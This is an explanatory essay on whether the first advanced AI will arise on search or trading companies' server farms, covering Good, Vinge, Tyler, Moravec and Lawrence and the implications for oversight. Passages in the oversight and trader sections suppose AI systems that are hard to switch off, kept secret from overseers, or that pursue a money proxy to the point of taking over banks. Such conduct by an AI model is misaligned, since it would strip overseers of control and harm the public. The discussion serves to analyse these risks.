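# Will the first advanced machine intelligences arise on large networked servers, and what would that mean for their oversight?

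## What exactly is being claimed?

Advanced machine intelligence means an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual tasks. Since the 2000s, a number of writers, many on personal websites and internet forums, have predicted that the first such system will arise on the large server networks of search companies or trading firms, connected to the internet from the start. Others expected a robot, an isolated laboratory machine, or a program that one gifted person writes at home. Some writers also suggested that the first system will arise without anyone intending to build it.

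The prediction combines claims about the system's hardware, who owns it, what it did before it became intelligent, and what its builders intended. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Servers, models and agents

A server is a computer that does work for other machines, called clients, over a network. When someone checks the weather on a phone, the phone is the client. It sends a request to a server, which looks up the forecast and sends it back. A server farm, or data centre, holds thousands of servers along with the power supply and cooling they need.

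A search engine runs on such servers, which copy web pages ahead of time, index their words and, when a query arrives, find and rank the matching pages in a fraction of a second. An automated trading system reads a stream of prices, and sometimes news, and sends buy and sell orders to an exchange without a person approving each one. By the end of the 2000s, both kinds of business were using very large numbers of computers. Google installed its millionth server on 9 July 2008, according to *I know when the Singularity will occur*, an undated forum post.

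Most current AI systems are models, which use large sets of numbers called parameters to turn an input into an output. Developers set the parameters by training the model. They feed it large amounts of text, images or other data, repeatedly measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones and adjusting the parameters slightly. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised processors weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer a query or carry out a task, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the calculation needed for training. Engineers call the amount of calculation in either case compute, and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

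A model can be trained in one place and run in another. A company can train an open-weight model in a data centre and then publish its parameters for anyone to download, and if the model is small enough, it will run on a laptop. The older predictions are about where a machine "arises", and it is often unclear whether that means where it is trained or where it runs.

Two more terms, "sensor" and "actuator", come from engineering. Tyler (2009) divided every active agent, animal or machine, into sensors, processing and actuators in *Ultimate Encephalization Quotient* and neighbouring blog posts. Sensors take in information, processing works on it, and actuators turn the result into action. In a robot these are cameras, chips and motors. For a system on a server, a sensor is any channel that brings in information, including web pages, queries and price feeds. An actuator is any channel through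 which the system changes something outside itself, such as orders, payments, messages or code. The word "agent" now has a narrower meaning in AI than in Tyler's posts. It refers to a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines could surpass their makers is older than the internet. The British mathematician Irving John Good gave talks on artificial intelligence in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the first draft of a paper that April, according to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The published version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent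 machine could design a better machine, which could do the same again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Later writers use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Good thought this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought its designers would need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both. Most of the paper's abstract describes a theory of how assemblies of neurons embody memory and meaning, and the abstract does not mention computer networks.

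They do appear in the work of Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, an article that began as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent
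- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge would have been surprised to see the event before 2005 or after 2030. He includes the networks' "associated users" in the second route, and goes on to treat it as a form of intelligence amplification, with millions of people supplying much of the intelligence. This route is easy to misremember as the internet coming alive by itself. Vinge comes closer to that popular version when he writes that once networked computers are inside everyday objects everywhere, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened".

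By the turn of the century the idea was common enough that *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web* (2001), an essay on the website KurzweilAI.net, opened by calling it "neither particularly new nor particularly insightful". The essay added a commercial argument that search companies, unlike robot makers, had a reason to build AI because hundreds of millions of people wanted better search and would pay for it. The hardware, though, was still the internet at large, as in the essay's example of SETI@home, a project in which three million personal computers sifted radio-telescope signals for signs of extraterrestrial life.

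Tim Tyler, who wrote the 2009 blog posts, expected machine intelligence to arise in data centres instead. In *Superintelligence*, the transcript of a talk, Tyler asked what its "driving problem" would be, meaning the practical task whose solution funds and steers a technology's development. Nuclear power, for instance, came out of the effort to build a bomb. Tyler ranked search companies first, stock-market traders second and conglomerates third, based mainly on money and access to big computers.

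The chronology of these pieces is uncertain because the talk and the entries in Lotus Artificial Life, Tyler's list of essays, are undated. That list includes *The Awakening Marketplace*, in which Tyler named three of the scenarios (super librarian, super security and super trader) and argued that the trader deserved more attention. The essay cites a fund manager's earnings for 2007, so it dates from 2008 or later. Tyler made the claim most bluntly in the 2010 comments under the forum post *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, writing that "machine intelligence is likely to start out as a server-side technology".

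### Four separate claims

Another commenter immediately objected to the word "server", pointing out that "client" and "server" are roles any machine can take on and that most servers need less computing power than the average desktop. The commenter had just rented a machine in a server farm and run a web browser on it, which made it both a client and a server. Tyler replied that anyone who disliked the word could substitute "large computer farm". The commenter still thought that wording changed the meaning, but had little doubt about the kind of hardware involved and agreed that the first machine intelligence was unlikely to be an iPhone app.

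The claim that remains after the exchange is the *hardware claim* that the first advanced AI will run on large server farms, not on personal computers or robots. It concerns the size of the installation, regardless of whether the machines in it answer requests from phones.

The *owner claim* adds that the builders will be firms that already run large networked services such as search or trading. This claim can be false even if the hardware claim is true. Tyler's example was the US National Security Agency, which had some of the world's biggest computers and very able staff, and which might keep any superintelligence it built confined to an underground basement for as long as possible. Such a machine would run on a server farm, but no search company or trading firm would have built it. A young company that rents its data centre would also be a counterexample.

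According to the *product claim*, the first advanced AI will grow out of the search engine or the trading system itself. *I know when the Singularity will occur* describes a future in which the owner claim holds but the product claim fails. Google designs an AI to use its network of servers and runs it between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time, when the load on them is lightest. The AI shares machines with the search engine but does not grow out of it. The post then adds a disclaimer that keeps only the owner claim, saying that its author did not really believe all of it, only that Google was more likely to win than any other single contender.

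Google's co-founder Larry Page came close to making the product claim publicly. At Stanford in May 2002, he said that the company would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence*. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require a machine with general, human-level intelligence. If Google had reached that goal by improving search year after year, the search engine would have become the AI, as Google's founders intended.

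So the product claim can be true even if the *unplanned-origin claim* is false. The unplanned-origin claim is that advanced AI will appear in a large networked system that nobody designed to be generally intelligent. hairyfigment (2015), in *AI origin question*, collected candidates: a better version of Apple's assistant Siri, programs that write advertisements or spam people will click on, a stock-trading program, a generator of viral music videos, an artificial programmer and a system that searches data for threats to national security. A commenter called Manfred answered that if people knew enough to make one of these generally intelligent by mistake, they would know enough to do it on purpose, and somebody would. hairyfigment asked whether somebody wouldn't first have used that knowledge to make a lot of money, before anyone could tell it was sufficient. This reply has some force, because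 Manfred's argument works best if builders can judge how close they are to general intelligence.

A planned origin can still surprise the researchers involved. Vinge imagined researchers whose earlier models had all been "catatonic" and who were just adjusting some parameters when a model woke up. They were trying to build an AI, so the case doesn't support the claim of an unplanned origin.

The four claims also don't form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. If a search company put its first advanced AI in a phone, the owner claim would be true and the hardware claim false. In Tyler's super trader scenario, a different exception, the stock market as a whole is the intelligent system. It is a network of human and machine traders across many countries, and the machine share grows until software does most of the work of allocating the world's capital. Many firms own parts of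 the system, but none owns or designed the whole.

### What other people expected

Some roboticists thought intelligence would come from machines that learn by perceiving and moving, such as Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Others pictured a lone programmer or a small team writing a program that rewrites itself into something far cleverer. *Foom & Doom 1* later defended this picture, with the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" in its subtitle. Brain emulation, in which a computer reproduces the workings of an actual human brain in detail, also had supporters, and Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave it several chapters of their book-length debate on how fast AI would advance. The remaining rival is a government machine in a secret facility, as in Tyler's super security scenario.

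These rival scenarios conflict with different parts of the server-farm prediction. The robot and the program in the basement contradict the hardware claim. A secret government machine is compatible with the hardware claim but contradicts the owner claim. Emulation need not contradict either claim, since a search company could emulate a brain in a large enough data centre, but an emulated brain is not an improved search engine.

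Even the basement project would use a room full of networked processors, so part of the disagreement was about budgets. In the 2010 thread, a commenter argued that the human genome holds only about 770 megabytes, so a fairly simple learning algorithm might be enough. A small group could run one on a cluster of consumer graphics processors performing a thousand trillion operations a second, which the commenter estimated would cost 5 to 20 million dollars. Another participant objected that the genome is the wrong measure because the thing to be modelled is the brain, which arises from the genome's interaction with its environment. The first commenter conceded having underestimated the processing power required. Tyler thought that larger groups with more money, data and fast machines would very probably beat small ones.

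### Why the origin matters to overseers

Regulators, company boards and safety staff have reason to care which of these claims is right, because where a system originates affects who owns it, what it can reach and who can switch it off.

If only the hardware and owner claims hold, and a search company has built its AI as a separate project, the company can stop the project and leave search running. If the product claim also holds, the AI is the search service. It already has channels to a vast number of users and advertisers, and switching it off means withdrawing a service people rely on every day. In the stock-market version, there is no single owner who could be ordered to stop the system, so a halt would need the agreement of exchanges and governments in several countries. The owner of a secret government machine may have firm control over it, but outsiders may not know there is anything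 to oversee.

Origin may also shape a system's goals. Tyler expected the librarian, the security machine and the trader to have different utility functions, meaning that each would try to maximise a different quantity. Tyler gave the example of a superintelligence built to accumulate money, which might take over the world bank and print dollar bills without creating much of value. A commenter on hairyfigment's post was more hopeful about commercial products, arguing that customers choose friendly software. Another replied that the market selects for "friendly-looking agents", and mentioned companies that sell personal data or cars with known dangerous defects.

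Tomasik's practical question in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* is where concerned people should direct their efforts. If a few developers will control the outcome, the people to influence are those developers and perhaps their corporate or military leaders. If society as a whole will shape how AI develops, governance structures and non-technical thinkers matter a lot. A server-based origin alone would not show which case holds, because a data centre can belong to one secretive company or serve thousands of customers who rent its machines.

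Running an AI on servers does make it easier to keep secret. Tyler's "server-side" comment answered a question about concealment among competitors in a race to build AI. A firm that sells software on a disc gives a copy to every customer and every rival, and it may want patents, which require disclosure, to protect its methods. If it keeps the program on its own servers instead, it sends out only the results. Tyler concluded that such a firm could rely on trade secrets, which are more secure than patents, need no lawyers to enforce them and never expire.

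## Why were search companies and trading firms expected to get there first?

Tyler made the fullest case for search and trading firms in the talk on superintelligence and its driving problem. Tyler pointed out that a driving problem need not be the technology's eventual main use. The ancient Greeks developed water power to grind grain into flour, and the first hot air balloons carried military signals. So the prediction could hold even if the first advanced AI isn't used mainly for search or trading, as long as one of those businesses pays for the work that produces it. Tyler also granted that some discoveries, such as penicillin and saccharin, had no driving problem and came about largely by chance, but then assumed, without argument, that superintelligence will have one.

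### Three clues

Tyler first considered who could afford the research. It will be expensive, and researchers with supercomputers get the hardware they need about ten years before researchers with desktops. That points to governments and large companies. Within governments, intelligence agencies such as the NSA have most of the computing power. Among companies, the owners of server farms have some of the biggest machines, and search companies also have an obvious use for a more intelligent one. Investment managers who trade stocks also run sophisticated algorithms on enormous computers.

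The second clue was the build-test cycle, the time it takes to build a version of something, test it and learn what to change. Mechanical sensors and actuators slow this cycle down, whereas a program that senses and acts over the internet can run its tests at broadband speed. But Tyler expected the network connection to become a bottleneck too, and suggested putting the program in an entirely artificial world instead. His example was the board game go, which demands deep play but can be played entirely inside a computer. Taken this far, the clue favours neither search companies nor trading firms, and it counts against the idea that the first system will be online from the start.

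The third clue concerned what Tyler called the core problem, getting machines to design machines. In his view, a machine is not superintelligent until it does this better than people do, and once it can, progress will speed up because people will no longer be part of the process. The task resembles that of programming language designers, who try to turn a high-level description of a problem into circuitry or code that solves it. Perhaps researchers should work on that directly. From this point of view, playing go and the stock market are mostly distractions.

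Tyler acknowledged that the clues conflict. Trading makes money, and a go program will sell for something, but tools that write programs are extremely hard to sell, so the paths that pay best seem to lead least directly to the goal. He resolved the conflict by proposing that money would have the most influence on where the first system comes from, and that the other two clues would shape how its builders work. This weighting is a judgement, and it doesn't explain why a firm getting rich by an indirect route would ever turn to the core problem.

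Tyler still had to rule out governments before he could narrow "organisations with money" to search companies, and he did so on impressions. He had trouble imagining the NSA's budget proposal for a superintelligent agent. The projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency, looked half-hearted to him, and its nearest thing to a superintelligent machine was probably a battle computer called Deep Green. Governments had paid for the forerunner of the internet, but they mostly funded academics, and companies had done most of the development in information technology. He therefore ranked search companies first, trading firms second and conglomerates third, though without much certainty.

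The ranking also varied between sources. Tyler, in *On General Machine Intelligence Strategies*, another undated talk, named search engines, stock-market investment firms and government security services as the likeliest candidates, and did not mention conglomerates. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, also looked at where the money was and concluded that the first general AI would probably descend from either a military machine or an advertising algorithm. The first clue is therefore useful for ruling out poor contenders, but not for choosing among rich ones.

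Ruling out poorly funded projects also requires assuming that there is no simple trick a lone inventor could find. Tyler defended this assumption in *The number of insights before superintelligence*. He compared machine intelligence with powered flight, where a few basic principles led to a long and complex engineering project. Speech recognition had improved slowly and painfully, and faster hardware did not fully explain the pace. He thought the best argument for a "magic bullet" was that the brain consists of billions of fairly simple cells, so anyone who understood the cells could copy the whole. But that would still leave attention, the layers of memory and the emotions to work out. He advised people working on the problem in basements and garages to look into getting hired, though he could not rule out a sudden breakthrough.

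*I know when the Singularity will occur* supports the same premise with a statistical argument. It argues that in recent decades, ambitious firsts such as the moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome have mostly come from large investments. A very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and read the genome alone, but nobody did. Two examples are a small sample, and people tend to remember big projects more readily than small ones. Even if the argument holds, it supports only the claim that whoever gets there first will have a great deal of money, not that it will be a search company or a trading firm.

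### Librarian, security agency and trader

In Tyler's essay *The Awakening Marketplace*, the super librarian develops at a search company, which has plenty of hardware and training data and must search intelligently to serve its customers well. The forum post *I know when the Singularity will occur* credits Google with the largest stores of online and personal information anywhere, and the largest library of scanned books, including textbooks. One commenter there doubted that the data would help with everything, because people learn from far less. The commenter expected a huge data set to matter most for "an automatic plagiarist of ideas", a machine that relies on recorded human knowledge and does little original problem-solving.

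For the super security scenario, Tyler pointed to secret government projects that already collected and analysed the world's data. Nobody free to talk about these projects knew how far along they were. That is a reason to keep considering the scenario, but the secrecy doesn't make it much more or less likely.

The essay gives most space to the super trader. A machine that learns by trial needs a score to compare each attempt with the last. For a search engine the score is debatable, because two people who type the same words may want different pages. For traders the score is money, which Tyler described as a universal scalar, a single number that controls access to resources. Traders act roughly as if they were trying to maximise it. They also compete constantly, so a trader who spots an opportunity slightly before the others gains at once. Their task is also broad, because deciding how best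 to allocate a share of the world's resources rewards a sophisticated understanding of the world. To show that funds would not run short, Tyler cited James Simons, whose computer-driven trading had earned him an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005 and $2.8 billion in 2007.

Tyler also favoured the trader because he thought a network spread over many countries could work on investment decisions, and so draw on more hardware, sooner, than a secret machine in a bunker. A librarian could not use such a network, which would be too slow to answer in real time. But in the talk he favoured big organisations because their computers are large and in one place. If scattered hardware is good enough, the owner of the largest server farm loses much of its advantage. The super trader is therefore poor support for the hardware claim, even though Tyler counted trading firms among the main candidates in both pieces.

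Tyler also worried about what goals such a machine would have. The example of a machine that prints dollar bills shows that money is an inaccurate proxy for what people value. Replacing money with something of more intrinsic worth, such as gold, wouldn't solve the problem, because the price of gold would collapse if a machine strip-mined the planet for it. Scoring the machine on a comprehensive portfolio of goods might limit the damage, though Tyler thought a complete portfolio would be extremely hard to draw up. He still found a trading AI more promising than a government or military one, because a technology spread among many owners is less likely to serve only a tiny minority.

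### How much is a hardware lead worth?

In the 2010 forum thread, Tyler put the server farms' lead over everyone else at five to ten years. A lead in years follows from a ratio of computing power and the rate at which computers improve:

lead = doubling time × log₂(ratio of computing power)

If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, as in a common version of Moore's law, an organisation with ten times as much power as its rivals is about five years ahead (3.3 doublings at 1.5 years each). One with a hundred times as much is ten years ahead. So Tyler's range corresponds to a ratio of between ten and a hundred.

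This was modest by the figures of the time. Shane Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, reported that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10¹³ operations a second, and that IBM would deliver a machine capable of 2 × 10¹⁶ in a little over a year. The ratio is 2,000, which makes the lead about 16 years, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different benchmarks. A million servers would have a 30-year lead over one similar machine if the program could be split a million ways without losing efficiency, but few programs can be.

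Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, gave two reasons why more computing power helps. Researchers searching for the right algorithm can test more candidates in the same time, and they can use a less efficient one. If an algorithm needs a hundred times more calculation than an ideal one, someone with a desktop computer has to keep looking for something better, while the owner of a server farm can run it as it is. Tyler relied on this argument in the thread.

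But Legg's overall conclusion gave Tyler's argument less support. Legg expected supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, and therefore thought computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". The main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. On that view, more computing power would speed up the search for them but wouldn't determine who would find them first.

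The commenter who had objected to the word "server" made a similar point from experience. As a postgraduate, the commenter had received supercomputer time to develop AI for scheduling factory work, had used every available clock cycle and had wished for more, but reckoned that practically the same paper could have come from work on an old 286, a personal-computer processor from the 1980s. Researchers expand their programs to fill whatever machine they have, so heavy use of a computer does not show that the work needed it. The commenter thought it very unlikely that theoretical breakthroughs would depend on having ten or a hundred times more computing power. That is the same lead as Tyler's five to ten years, but the two disagreed about how much it mattered.

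Tyler replied that owners of server farms probably also have better funding and like-minded colleagues. The commenter accepted this and suspected that the funding and colleagues mattered more than the servers.

The hardware claim holds up well in the exchange. Calling a server a role rather than a kind of machine changes the prediction's wording but not its content, and the sceptical commenter expected anyone who made the theoretical progress to use every computer they could afford. The commenter treats the large computer as a consequence of the breakthrough and Tyler treats it as a cause, but in both accounts the first system runs on one.

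The claim about who would own the first such machine is weaker. If funding and colleagues matter most, investors can supply both to a company that has never run a search engine, and that company can then buy or rent the hardware. It can copy public web pages, as anyone can, but it can't easily buy a record of what millions of people searched for and which results they chose. A search company's remaining advantages are therefore its private data and its daily need for better answers. How much they help depends on whether the route to general intelligence involves search at all.

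A company can also be the favourite and still be unlikely to win. A commenter on the forum post about Google compared the race to a lottery with a thousand tickets, in which one person holds ten and everybody else holds one. The person with ten has a better chance than any other player but will almost certainly lose.

### Google as an AI project

Google's founders described their product as unfinished AI almost from the start. In an interview the Academy of Achievement published as *Larry Page*, Page said that "artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google". Fortune (2025) dates the interview to October 2000, when Google had a quarter of the search market and, by Page's account, was making $80 million a year from search advertising. Page said the ultimate search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, and could answer practically any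 question because almost everything is on the web. "We're nowhere near doing that now," he added, but the company could get incrementally closer, and that was basically what it worked on.

Five years later, in *Turing's Cathedral* (2005), the historian of technology George Dyson described a visit to Google, which was then scanning whole libraries. One of his hosts told him that Google was scanning the books not for people but "to be read by an AI." The remark shows that at least one person at Google thought of the work this way, but it does not show that an AI project with a use for the books existed. The scans also had the ordinary purpose of making books searchable.

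Dyson had his own theory of why a search engine might matter. In a conventional computer, every instruction has to name the exact location of the data it works on, and one wrong digit can halt the program. Living cells don't use addresses. A molecular instruction amounts to "do this with the next copy of that which comes along", which is far more robust. A search engine lets people find things on the network by content, without knowing where they are. Once programs can do the same, Dyson argued, they can work with one another without a programmer specifying where or when, and such programs would inevitably colonise the map that Google was making. He also quoted Alan Turing's 1948 remark that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". But Turing's kinds of search include looking for a proof or a good chess move, whereas a search engine retrieves pages that somebody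 has already written.

Page's and Dyson's accounts also leave out advertising, which at one time brought in 99 per cent of Google's revenue, according to the Academy of Achievement. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence* opens with a passage by the *New York Times* writer Saul Hansell about Google's system for selecting advertisements, which Google called one of the most sophisticated AI systems ever built. The system used millions of variables about users and advertisers to predict what each person would respond to. If money steers development, as Tyler thought, selecting advertisements is at least as plausible a driving problem as building the librarian.

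### Why should a better search engine become generally intelligent?

Search engineers try to improve some measure of how well their engine ranks pages, such as how often people find what they want among the first few results. Engineers at trading firms try to raise profit for a given amount of risk. Both objectives are narrow, and it isn't obvious why getting better at either would enable a machine to write a novel or plan a hospital.

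Some researchers thought specialized systems would not develop into general intelligence. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as the skills needed to acquire knowledge in any field, "the ability to learn anything", and proposed a "direct path" of designing a system with those skills from the beginning. A more recent paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, cautions that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities outside it.

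Google's early software greatly improved search by counting links, without understanding the words on any page. Older search engines ranked pages by how often a word appeared on them, so a search for "Stanford" returned random pages that mentioned Stanford. Page told the Academy of Achievement how he had collected the links between pages and ranked each page by the links that pointed to it. Stanford's home page, with 10,000 incoming links, came out on top. Simons's earnings can similarly be read as showing that computer trading could pay for a great deal of research, but also that a firm could make billions with software that nobody would call generally intelligent.

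In reply, Tyler agreed that the driving problems are narrow but said a machine will need considerable breadth to excel at them. He compared a narrow project to a wedge, which needs a thin tip to get in, and said, "Breadth comes later." He added that machines have so far succeeded by doing what brains do badly, because human labour is cheap and hard to compete with. No person could do the job of a search engine, so a search engine can pay for itself long before it matches people at anything else.

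That last argument explains how the project gets funded, but it weakens the case that the machine would be general. A company whose machine makes money because it differs from people has little commercial reason to give it the skills people already have. Advanced machine intelligence has to include those skills, even where human labour is cheap.

A better answer starts from prediction, a single task with a single score that knowledge from any field can improve. To forecast the price of coffee, it helps to know that frost has hit Brazil, that frost kills coffee plants and that new trees take years to bear fruit. Knowing chemistry makes it easier to predict the next word in a chemistry textbook. According to *How to Predict (Sequences) with Bayes, MDL, and Experts*, most passive machine-learning tasks, including pattern recognition, classification and time-series forecasting, can also be restated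 as predicting the next item in a sequence.

The score counts the bits needed to store a text. If a program assigns probability *p* to the symbol that comes next, an ideal code can store that symbol in −log₂ *p* bits. A symbol assigned a probability of one half takes one bit, and a symbol assigned one chance in 1,024 takes ten. The total for a whole text is the size of the compressed file, so better predictions produce smaller files, and researchers can measure their progress by file size.

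In the comments under *Which are the useful areas of AI study?*, a participant who linked to Tyler's websites called sequence prediction "the number 1 driving problem" and recommended working on it through compression. Another participant objected that a program with very detailed knowledge of patterns in English would compress a textbook almost as well as one that also understood the subject. This participant added that compression had improved before without any conceptual progress towards AI, as when engineers adopted Huffman coding, a 1952 method that gives common symbols short codes. The first participant replied that better prediction does make a machine more intelligent if it already uses prediction to choose its actions.

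The objection is right about the early gains, most of which come from spelling, grammar and stock phrases, but it is weaker for later ones. Once a program has learned those patterns, more of its remaining errors occur where the next word depends on a fact or a chain of reasoning, and it can reduce those errors only by getting the fact or the reasoning right. A small reduction in file size may therefore reflect a large gain in ability. How far a real program would improve this way was an open question at the time, and the mathematics of compression could not resolve it.

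Even if predicting text or prices well demands a model of the world, that doesn't quite support the product claim. Ranking pages is a different task, and counting links already did it fairly well. A search engine that must reply in a fraction of a second also has little time for computation on each query. To get the benefits of prediction, a search company would have to train a new system to predict, which might later improve the search engine. Other organisations with enough text and computers could do the same. The argument fits trading firms better, because forecasting prices is part of their business, but prices are noisy, and a firm can profit from small regularities without knowing what causes them.

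### The programmer as an implementation detail

In *The Awakening Marketplace*, Tyler also considered adding a super-programmer to the list of candidates and giving it considerable weight. Intelligent agents will probably be able to improve themselves, and programming is likely to be the most important skill for this at first. Tyler accepted this as one way to look at it, but he also offered another, in which software engineering is an implementation detail. Programs have to do something, so there must still be an application, such as search or trading, and the programming skill will develop to serve it.

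This is in tension with the third clue, which treats the design of machines by machines as the core of the problem. The two were compatible for Tyler because he expected tools that write programs to be very hard to sell, so a company in another line of business would have to fund the skill that mattered most. If customers will pay for programming itself, that funding is unnecessary and the conflict between the clues mostly disappears. Programming then brings in money, has a short build-test cycle because a computer can run code and check the result within seconds, and is the core problem or very close to it. In that case Tyler's own clues favour a company that sells programming over a search engine or a trading desk.

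## Does a machine on a server have the senses and the reach that intelligence needs?

A program that writes software has all the sensors and actuators it needs on its own computer, where it can read the files, run the code and collect the error messages. It's less obvious how a machine on a server could come to understand kitchens, illnesses or people's intentions, and some researchers have argued that such understanding requires a body.

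### Senses without a body

Tyler wanted to keep mechanical sensors and actuators out of the build-test cycle, and hypothetical figures show how much time that saves. If a robot arm needs ten seconds to try a grip, register the result and reset, it can make 8,640 attempts a day. A program that gets a reply from a website in a tenth of a second can make 864,000. If the program and the thing it acts on share a computer and each attempt takes a millisecond, it can make over 86 million. This last gain is why Tyler went further and moved from the internet to the game of Go.

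Go has other advantages for a learner. The board shows the whole position, the rules determine the winner, and a program can return to any earlier position and try another move. A trading program can't undo a sale to see what would have happened if it had kept the share. In 2016 DeepMind's learning program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still by playing only against itself, though neither program could do anything except play go.

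Writing code is a better compromise, because a machine can retry it as freely as a move in Go, and the finished program is useful in the outside world. Training on text avoids the problem in another way. The model learns from people's experience second-hand by predicting what they have written, so it doesn't have to act on anything while it learns.

### The case for a body

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that intelligence follows from mobility. Much of his evidence came from animals. A creature that travels keeps meeting new circumstances, and a wrong move can take it over a cliff, so evolution favours those that handle surprises well. Large plants stay put and show no tendency towards intelligence. Most molluscs are shellfish fixed in one place, but their relatives the octopus and squid are highly mobile and have big brains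 and excellent eyes. By Moravec's dating, their ancestors split from ours a billion years ago, before brains or eyes existed, so intelligence must have evolved at least twice.

Moravec saw the same pressure in laboratories. An arm on an assembly line meets nearly identical conditions every time, so specialised methods work best. A roaming robot can't rely on those methods. Moravec imagined telling one to go through the third door along a hall and fetch a cup. Because of garish posters and poor light, the robot fails to recognise the second door, miscounts, and heads through the fourth door into a stairwell. It avoids falling only because a separate process constantly checks for drops. He concluded that mobile robots were the likeliest route to common sense and to learning from experience.

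The animal evidence is weaker than it looks. Slugs and worms move about too, yet by Moravec's own count they have only a thousand nerve cells. His explanation also depends on variety and danger, and travel is only one way to find them. A machine connected to the internet can stay in one place and still meet questions nobody has asked before, websites that changed overnight and people trying to trick it.

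A computer on a server can also control a robot. Moravec's Stanford Cart, which he retired in 1980, was a camera on wheels that a large mainframe steered by remote control, so it was in effect the mainframe's sensor and actuator. The Cart moved a metre at a time, with about 15 minutes of calculation before each move, and took some five hours to cross a large room.

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, argued that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. He thought people have the opposite impression because their ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting good at seeing and moving, and perhaps less than a hundred thousand on rational thought. Imitating rational thought, he thought, was about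 a millionth of the problem. He expected robots with the abilities of a reptile in 2000–2010, a mammal in 2010–2020, a primate in 2020–2030 and a human in 2030–2040.

If Moravec was right that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning, however, machines should master reasoning first. That counts against his proposal to reach intelligence by building mobile robots, because advanced machine intelligence means skill at intellectual tasks, most of which don't require moving anything.

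The systems of 2026 fit this order. Models trained mainly on text, images and code now do a wide range of professional work. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a statement on OpenAI's website, describes the company's GPT-6 Astra as state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. Robots have lagged behind Moravec's timetable. He thought the robots of the 2010s might become the largest industry on earth, but they did not, and robots that can do household chores are still uncommon. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, in surroundings as varied and dangerous as those Moravec had in mind, but they are not general thinkers.

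Bodies may still have mattered indirectly. People wrote the training text, and they know that a tipped glass spills because they have seen it happen. A machine that learns from their descriptions depends on their mobility. It will also miss whatever they never wrote down, such as exactly how hard to grip an egg, which may be partly why robots are behind.

Moravec himself expected the robots of the 2020s to do most of their trial and error in fast simulation, because physical practice is slow and dangerous, which is Tyler's argument applied to robots. He even imagined that robot minds would sometimes "retire into large computers" for intense thinking.

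### How much can a mind tell others?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence used the word "embodiment" in a different sense. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, proposed that the basic difference between human and machine intelligence is how much each computes relative to how much it can communicate:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

Lawrence used an estimate of about 10¹⁸ operations a second to simulate a human brain, and about 100 bits a second for talking or reading, so a person's ratio of computation to communication is about 10¹⁶. A desktop computer performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second and could send 10⁹ bits a second, a ratio of about 10. People can therefore share only a tiny fraction of what goes on in their heads, while a computer can pass on much of what it works out.

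Lawrence thought this limit on communication had shaped human intelligence. Because people can say so little, each of them needs a detailed model of the others to work out what a small signal means. In one of his examples, a man whose partner's mother has been seriously ill comes home, finds his partner sitting in silence and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he has worked out what happened. Machines that can transmit their whole state to each other don't need to guess in this way.

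If this argument is right, intelligence can still exist on servers, but it will be of a different kind. The difference would matter most for tasks that depend on understanding people, such as negotiation.

But the ratio depends on which channel one measures. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it does roughly two operations per active parameter. With 100 billion active parameters, that is 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so the model does around 10¹⁰ operations for every bit it writes. That is a billion times Lawrence's figure for a computer. A model talking to a customer is therefore much more locked in than a desktop computer copying files, though its ratio is still a million times below Lawrence's figure for a person.

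Training on text also exposes the model to the human communication bottleneck. Writers leave out what they expect readers to fill in, and a program can't predict their next words well unless it fills in some of what is missing. Lawrence's contrast applies better to communication between machines, since two copies of a model can exchange files faster than any two people can communicate.

### Reading, writing and paying

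By late 2026, firms selling personal agents had greatly extended what a machine on a server could do in the world. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse reads a user's email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and pays with the user's card, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI unveiled its rival, Dots, three weeks later. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects.

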